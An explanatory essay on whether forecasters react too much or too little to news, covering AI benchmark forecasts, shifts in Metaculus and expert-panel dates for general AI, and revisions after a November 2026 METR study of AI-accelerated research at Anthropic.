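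Comparing belief movement with uncertainty reduction doesn't require a model of the news either, though thin trading can distort the comparison. Suppose traders' opinions stay the same for 100 hours while the last traded price alternates hourly between 50 and 52 cents, as buyers and sellers take turns. That adds 100 × 0.02², or 0.04, to movement, which is 16% of the uncertainty in an even bet. This would look like overreaction. Using the midpoint of the bid and ask prices instead of traded prices removes most of it.

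The price of a contract that pays out in a year can depend on interest rates as well as the odds, a problem that sports bets avoid. If an event has a 90% chance and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, they should pay only about 86.5 cents for a $1 payout, unless the exchange pays interest. The price will then rise towards 90 cents as the payout date approaches, even with no news, and a researcher could mistake this for drift.

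Finally, related contracts should have consistent prices. On Intrade, contracts on a win for either team and on a draw should together cost $1, since exactly one of them pays out. Gil and Levitt found 73 occasions when a trader could have made a certain profit from a mismatch. These lasted about 14 seconds on average and were worth less than $800 in total. The same check works for the candidates in an election, and for contracts with different deadlines, because an event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year. Contracts can pass this check even if they have all moved too far, or not far enough, after the same news.

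## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, such as exam questions or programming tasks, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasting platforms and surveys ask people to predict the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. These questions settle within months or a few years, so researchers can measure the errors, although nobody can calculate a fair probability minute by minute, as researchers can for a basketball game.

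Forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. That might mean they underreact to news about AI, but a forecast can also be too low because it started too low.

### Low forecasts and weak reactions

Suppose the right forecast for next year's best score on a benchmark is 30%. Then a company publishes a better training method, and the right forecast rises to 50%. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, revise their figures.

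| | Before the news | After the news | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right forecast | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Ana | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | +10 |

After the news, Ana's and Ben's forecasts are both ten points too low. Ana reacted by the right amount but had started ten points too low, while Ben started with the right forecast and underreacted.

Over many benchmarks, the error-on-revision slope would distinguish Ana from Ben. Ana's slope would be zero, because her error is +10 whether the news is good or bad, and Ben's would be positive. The test needs forecasts of the same score from before and after the news, and it works best when some of the news is bad. Bad news is scarce here because the best score so far can never fall, so it comes mainly when months pass without a new record.

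### Two rounds on the same benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

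| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on technical writing. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The result was still a surprise. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

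In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85% by then. Because progress on a benchmark usually slows after a large initial gain, he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He settled on 73% after seeing the forecast on Metaculus, another forecasting platform.

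| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Forecasts from Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Hypermind's were too low on both. Steinhardt judged in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's predicted range.

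The Metaculus crowd did less well at a longer range. In July 2022 it expected the record on the MATH benchmark to be 88% in June 2025. The record had already reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), though the two figures come from separate questions whose rules may differ.

### Other measures of AI progress

Forecasts about AI are not always too low. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on Metaculus with 111 questions, of which 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell within the crowd's predicted range. If the forecasts were unbiased, the outcomes should be spread evenly across those ranges, and for all the questions together they were.

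When Prieto separated the questions by type, he found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These opposite errors had cancelled out, a problem Fama also saw in average share-price reactions. Prieto doubted whether some of the other measures were relevant to AI progress. One computing question, for example, was about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

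General accuracy scores don't show the direction of the errors either. In 2023 Metaculus examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and found that its crowd had an average squared error of 0.207, better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The crowd could have earned that score whether it expected too much progress or too little.

### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

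Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI and biology or superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
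|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of reaching at least the actual score, since any exact score is very unlikely.

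If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four results had been independent, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the chance would be higher, up to 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. This is strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but much weaker than four independent misses would be.

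The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved.

### Hits and misses in 2025

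In its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
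|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, depending on the benchmark, so the ranges were about the right width.

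The forecasters had reasons for each of the larger errors. On Cybench, some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected rapid progress because companies were training their models to do well on it.

Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the shortfall. Epoch doubted this because it believed that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, so a forecast of 88% would be hard to reach however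 fast AI improves.

The close forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version of the benchmark to address errors in 42% of its problems, so the 40.7% outcome was an imprecise measurement.

The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The crowd in the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, had slightly overestimated economic measures. Forecasters therefore do not consistently overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

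### The expert panel's 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

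The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a note at the end of the post. At the time of the survey, the leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before. The jump from 7% to 33% was therefore a difference of four problems, and the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems.

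In spring 2026 the panel forecast the 80% time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

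The public's forecast was thus already too low, and the horizon would reach the experts' median if it grew by another 18 minutes. That median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to about 6 hours by the end of December.

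As of early October 2026, the question is still open, and METR may struggle to settle it precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours, and the Mythos preview's horizon was already at least that long. The experts' forecasts will probably turn out too low, but nobody yet knows by how much.

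### Did forecasts move too little after news?

Most of these results compare one forecast with one outcome, so they can show that a forecast was too low, as with MMLU, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro, but not that anyone underreacted to news. Two questions have forecasts from both before and after a major announcement.

In August 2021 the Hypermind crowd forecast a MATH score of 21% in June 2023. After Google published the Minerva result, the crowd raised its forecast for the same date to 64.1%, and the actual score was 69.6%. The forecast rose by 43 points, about 89% of the 49 points needed to match the outcome. The missing 11% may not be underreaction, because the 2023 record came from a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not released when the crowd revised its forecast.

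The other case is FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The forecast overshot by a quarter of the amount it rose, a ratio of −0.25. This looks like mild overreaction, though different people may have answered before and after.

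The forecasters may also have reacted correctly to a misleading number. The 25% score for o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but the final result depended on Epoch's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Forecasters who started from 25% would naturally have expected too high a score at the end of the year.

Other evidence suggests that some forecasters overlooked news. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in June 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time their answers were due. Their forecasts in the second stage were much higher. Steinhardt suggests they may have run out of time in the first stage, and that experts may have done better simply because they had heard of the result.

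Hypermind's MMLU forecast is the clearest sign of a whole crowd underreacting. Steinhardt calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score 74.2%, yet the crowd expected 72.5% a year later. One reader of his review wondered whether the median included forecasts that people had never updated. If so, the crowd's forecast could lag even though every active participant reacted fully, as in the sticky-information model of economists' forecasts. But without the crowd's earlier forecast for the same date, nobody can tell how much of the error predated the news.

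Two measured reactions, one slightly too small and one slightly too large, are far too few to estimate a slope. The data support the claim that many benchmark forecasts were too low, but not that forecasters generally revise too little after an announcement.

### Do the errors repeat?

If forecasters learn from their mistakes, one round's errors should not predict the next round's. Hypermind's forecasts were too low on both MATH and MMLU in 2022 and again in 2023. The error fell from 38 points to 6 on MATH but rose from 10 to 14 on MMLU. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 also forecast too low on the AI questions, as did the expert panel of late 2025. But the 2025 survey and the Metaculus crowd's 2023 forecasts had errors in both directions.

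Hypermind's 2023 forecasts were too low by an average of about ten points. Adding ten points to the 2025 survey's forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have barely reduced the average size of the error, from 10.1 points to 9.8. The correction would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. It would also have improved the experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast, raising it from 14% to 24%.

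These rounds also involved different people. The 2025 respondents expected unusually fast progress in AI, so their better results may reflect who answered the survey rather than what forecasters had learned since 2022. But within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than those who expected them later.

Projecting the recent trend can predict benchmark scores as well as people do. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, and the groups' median forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. The Institute used a similar projection for ForecastBench, its test of how well language models predict real events. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, it estimated that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January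 2028. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it concluded by autumn 2026 that they probably had. The comparison is inexact because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

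## Forecast dates for general AI after major announcements

General AI means, roughly, a single system that can do most of the mental work that people do. Forecasts of when it will arrive may take decades to check, while forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a few years. Until general AI exists, researchers can't calculate the errors in forecasts of its arrival, so they can only study how the forecast dates moved as companies announced new systems.

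### Two date questions on Metaculus

Metaculus runs two questions about when general AI will arrive, one with a weaker definition. The table's first three rows come from The Decoder's spring 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

| When the crowd made the forecast | Weaker version | Stronger version |
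|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both forecast dates moved much earlier in the year to spring 2023. In that year Google published its Minerva results on maths problems, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The Decoder thought language models were probably the reason. The timing fits, but two readings a year apart can't show which release changed the forecasts, or whether they changed suddenly or over months. The number of forecasters on the weaker question also grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747 in spring 2023, so some of the change may come from new forecasters who had never believed the later date.

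During 2025 the crowd moved its forecasts later, despite OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath in December 2024 and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. By July 2026 its date for the stronger version of general AI was a year later than in spring 2023, and its date for the weaker version was more than two and a half years later. The crowd had earlier forecast the weaker version for January 2026, but that month passed without a system that met the conditions.

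### What a system must do to count

For the weaker question, a single system must do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. It must solve the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and without special training. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge and be able to explain what it is doing.

The stronger question adds a two-hour test, not limited to text, in which people try to expose the system as a machine. The system must also have expert knowledge in many fields and be able to use a robot to assemble a car kit from instructions or a demonstration.

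Because one system has to meet every condition, the hardest condition largely determines the date. Suppose forecasters see an 80% chance that some system will meet the conversation and knowledge conditions by 2030, and a 30% chance that it will meet the robot condition. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 24%. An impressive new chatbot that raises the 80% to 95% would raise the chance of both to only 28.5%, while a robot demonstration that raises the 30% to 50% would raise it to 40%.

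This may be why the stronger date barely moved after 2023 while benchmark scores kept setting records. It also makes the earlier drop of almost 26 years harder to justify, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not handle physical objects. But the conditions are linked. Progress in language could be a sign that the same methods will work on robots, and it attracts money and researchers to the whole field. A forecaster who believed this would have had good reason to bring the date forward after GPT-4.

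### How much news does a fall of 26 years imply?

A change in a forecast date can look much larger than the change in belief behind it. Suppose the crowd thought general AI had the same chance of arriving each year. The median forecast was 35 years away in spring 2022, which implies a yearly chance of about 2%, and eight and a half years away in spring 2023, which implies about 8%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 would then have risen from 19% to 55%.

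That revision is large but not absurd, raising the odds about fivefold. In the example of the red and blue bags, one red ball tripled the odds and two multiplied them by nine, so to justify the revision, the year's news would have to be stronger evidence than one red ball and weaker than two. Nobody knows how strong it was, but a forecaster could reasonably think GPT-4 was that informative.

The forecast date for the stronger form of general AI could not have kept moving earlier at that rate for long, because within about four months it would have matched the current date.

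### Why a date can slip without anyone making a mistake

Suppose general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived, and forecasters know this. The chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9^n, which falls to one half after 6.6 years, so the median forecast is 6.6 years away. If a year passes without its arrival, the chance is still 10% a year and the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date has moved a year later. The date will keep moving a year later every year until general AI arrives.

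This predictable move doesn't violate the martingale property, which applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. The probability of arrival within five years starts at 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If a year passes without the event, four of the five years remain and the probability falls to 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. If the event happens, the probability becomes 100%. The expected probability after one year is therefore 0.9 × 34% + 0.1 × 100%, or 41%, so the expected change is zero.

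Forecast dates that keep slipping are therefore weak evidence of bias, much as months without a devaluation were weak evidence that peso traders were biased. How fast a date should slip depends on how forecasters spread probability over the coming years. If they think general AI is certain to arrive within 20 years and equally likely at any time until then, their median date is ten years away. If a year passes without general AI, 19 years remain and the median is nine and a half years away, so the date has slipped by only half a year.

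These two rules give a rough idea of how the Metaculus dates would have changed if the crowd had learned nothing between April 2023 and July 2026 except that general AI had not arrived.

| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2026, same chance every year | Spring 2029 | Early 2035 |
| July 2026, equally likely up to a limit | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2033 |
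| Actual forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The stronger date moved later, but by less than either rule implies, so the crowd seems, on balance, to have treated the news of those three years as a reason to expect general AI sooner. The weaker date falls between the dates the two rules imply, so it could reflect good news, bad news or none. Both comparisons treat the crowd as one person with one simple set of beliefs, but the crowd had many more members in July 2026 than in 2023.

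### The same 264 people, nine months apart

Researchers have to survey the same people twice to rule out changes in membership as the cause of a shift in forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asking 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

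Over nine months of announcements, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point.

Newcomers can't have caused the small average rise, though people who dropped out between the surveys might have revised differently. The rise doesn't show an error either. Forecasters who get good news should revise upward together, and one revision isn't enough to tell whether the next will be in the same direction.

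These revisions concern AI's impact, not the date of general AI. On dates, the institute reported only its spring 2026 answers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

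The experts' date is not directly comparable with the Metaculus one. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%, and would reach 50% around 2057. Ten weeks after the survey closed, the Metaculus crowd's date for its stronger question was October 2032. The panel's definition leaves out robots, but it requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The gap between the two groups is far larger than any move in either Metaculus date since 2023, so a reader who compares one group's old forecast with the other's new one could mistake that gap for a revision.

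### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Some forecasters have repeatedly published dates under their own names. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027.

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated.

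Newspapers reported this as a delay, but the group's own forecast dates had moved less than its model's. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's dates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". He gave a new date of around 2030.

About three months later he reversed direction, moving his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. They count an automated coder as having arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

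Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later during 2025, while the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their date moved it earlier. The forecasters define general AI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts. They also read the same news and one another's posts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

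A forecast date that moves later and then earlier again is not by itself a sign of error. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of general AI by 2030 at 30%, lowers it to 20%, and then returns to 30%. If she updates correctly, the chance that she will ever go from 20% back to 30% is at most 2/3, because a 2/3 chance of reaching 30% already accounts for the whole 20%. The first step has a probability of at most 7/8 by the same reasoning, since it raises the chance that general AI does not arrive by 2030 from 70% to 80%. The full swing can therefore have a probability of up to 58%. Ten such swings in a row would have a probability below 0.5%, and would be good evidence that her opinions were changing for no good reason.

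### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a company releases a model such as GPT-4, many people who had not worried about AI causing a catastrophe try it and become much more worried. Carlsmith had no objection to this if the model was better than they had expected. But if they could already tell that the next few models would be much better, and that seeing them would be frightening, he argued that they should have been more worried beforehand.

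His argument applies the martingale property to fear. A person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs she might later hold, weighted by their likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% therefore cannot also think she is more than 50% likely to one day put it at 2% or higher, because those futures alone would push the average above 1%. Likewise, she can't think she is more than 10% likely to one day put it at 10%. Anyone who calls the risk negligible should be very confident of never becoming seriously worried.

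Carlsmith thought people break this rule because they react to what they can see and touch. They may accept in the abstract that AI will improve, but the improvement feels real only when they use the new system. He compared them with people who have always known they will die but see their lives differently when a doctor tells them they have a few months left.

The argument has several limits, some of which Carlsmith set out himself. As in the bag example, a correct forecaster can know that her estimate will probably move in a particular direction, provided that the less likely move is larger. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be alarmingly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her current estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She then has an 80% chance of raising her estimate by 8 points and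 a 20% chance of lowering it by 32.

The rule also restricts what one person may expect at one time, so a history of rising worry doesn't by itself show that anyone broke it. People who became more worried after GPT-4 may have been surprised by how good it was. To show a mistake, a critic needs evidence that they had expected a model that good or could easily have predicted one.

Even a correct median date usually moves later as time passes. In the example with a 10% yearly chance, it does so in nine years out of ten. If big releases sometimes provide real news and quiet periods provide none, a careful crowd would move its date much earlier after some releases and later in between. The Metaculus crowd did roughly this from 2022 to 2025.

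Carlsmith did not want people to keep old figures just to look consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake and say 10%. A forecaster who revises in small steps to avoid embarrassment would produce the predictable drift that Nordhaus found in economists' forecasts.

### November 2026

On 5 November 2026, a METR study of Anthropic set off a wave of forecast revisions. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, they measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all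 the evidence, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

More computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to Anthropic's own use of AI. If AI was already speeding up AI research this much, later systems might arrive sooner and speed it up further.

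Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, focusing on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. All the authors now expected it in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named the METR study as the biggest reason for the change, and their forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slowed progress.

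Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times, which is about what 80% of METR's extra 0.9 would give. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. When they kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. Their simpler projections of recent trends mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

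Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate follows Bayes' rule, but it treats the 1.7 as a known fact. The estimate is uncertain, so the correct response is smaller. Raising a 4% probability to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If METR would be only ten times as likely to report such a figure when the claim is true, the probability should rise to 29%. The authors can fairly reply that the estimate gave them reason to distrust the model that produced the 4%, and that other evidence also influenced them.

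The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people were surprised. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He wrote that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times with its Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier. The figure published with its Haiku 5.5 model was about 1.7 times, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both. He concluded that anyone making a major revision now was probably right to do so but must have made a mistake before.

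In a second post, on 18 November, Mowshowitz described many of the revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously". But he worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome and not just a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

A major revision does not always mean that the earlier forecast was a mistake, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance sometimes happen. Mowshowitz's case is stronger because Anthropic's figures were already public. On his account, the METR study resembles the front-page article about EntreMed, which moved the share price months after the science was published. The comparison is imperfect because METR is independent, while Anthropic has an interest in how people see its progress. METR's confirmation was news to anyone who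 had doubted the company's figures, and so was its finding that extra computing power was not the cause.

How much confirmation it provided is harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgment. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other doubts that METR raised. The index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look fast. METR saw nothing that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study and it had little confidence in that finding.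 On the other hand, it may have underestimated future acceleration if AI takes over more of the research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that forecasters have been relying on the wrong data. He cites OpenAI and Google records of how their staff use AI. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or projections from METR's earlier measurements implied. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, so it doesn't contradict the 1.9 figure. Both could be right if AI were speeding up progress on benchmarks faster than it was learning to do messy work on its own.

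### Underreaction, on thin evidence

Between early 2020 and July 2026 the weaker Metaculus date moved from 2050 to 2028, and from spring 2022 the stronger one moved from 2057 to 2032. On its own, this shift fits a crowd that was slow to take in good news about AI, but it fits equally well a crowd that began with a date much too late and then reacted correctly, like the forecaster Ana in the benchmark example. If the crowd had underreacted badly in the year to spring 2023, the stronger date should have kept moving earlier afterwards. Adjusted for the passage of time, it did move slightly earlier, but far less than it had in that year.

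Overreaction has less support. The crowd's forecast fell from 2057 to 2031 and later rose by only one year, whereas an overreaction would have been followed by a return most of the way to 2057. The AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025 is a better candidate. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research, and eleven months later it concluded from METR's study that the speed-up was larger than its members had thought possible. But this is one group's change of mind about one parameter, and METR's estimate is itself uncertain.

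The best evidence of underreaction is that experienced forecasters made large revisions in November 2026, when much of the information was already public. This evidence is weak because the people who wrote about the study were mostly those whose forecasts it had changed, and anyone who had already reacted in September had less reason to announce a new date. The revisions were also only days old when Mowshowitz wrote, too soon to see any drift or reversal.

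All of these forecasts concern one technology and respond to the same few announcements, so they amount to perhaps three or four independent moves. By comparison, the evidence that share prices moved too little after good and bad profits comes from thousands of earnings reports. The moves in the general AI dates slightly favour underreaction, but they are too few to predict which way the dates will move next.

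## How to read a move in a crowd forecast on an AI question

Suppose a company announces a new AI system, and over the next week a forecasting platform's probability that some milestone will be reached by the end of 2030 rises from 20% to 28%. The probability may then keep rising, fall back or stay where it is. Part of the rise may come from how the platform calculates the figure rather than from forecasters changing their minds.

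### How the displayed number lags

Metaculus displays a weighted median that counts only each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the newer ones more weight. If a question has N forecasters, roughly √N of them must make or update a forecast to change the displayed figure substantially. The example below gives the nth oldest forecast a weight of e^√n, which has about this effect.

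Suppose 100 people have forecast the probability of a milestone, and their forecasts are spread evenly between 10% and 30%, so the median is 20%. An announcement then justifies raising every forecast by eight percentage points. In the first week, twenty people return to the question and raise their forecasts by the full eight points. The rest are busy or have not yet heard the news.

| People who have returned | Their share of the weight | Displayed figure | Median with equal weights |
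|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 22.0% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 43% | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| 20 (end of first week) | 69% | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| 40 | 92% | 27.4% | 23.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

After the first week, the display rises another 2.5 points without further news. Everyone who returned made the right revision, but a researcher comparing the later rise with the first would calculate a slope of 2.5/5.5, or +0.45, and might conclude that forecasters had underreacted. The same thing happens in the sticky-information model of economists' forecasts. Recency weights greatly shorten the lag but don't remove it.

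Forecasters on AI questions seem to rarely revise their predictions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an Effective Altruism Forum analysis using data from March 2023, found an average of 200 forecasts and 104.5 forecasters per AI question, or less than one revision per person.

Metaculus now automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. That is about five weeks for a one-year question and two years for a twenty-year question.

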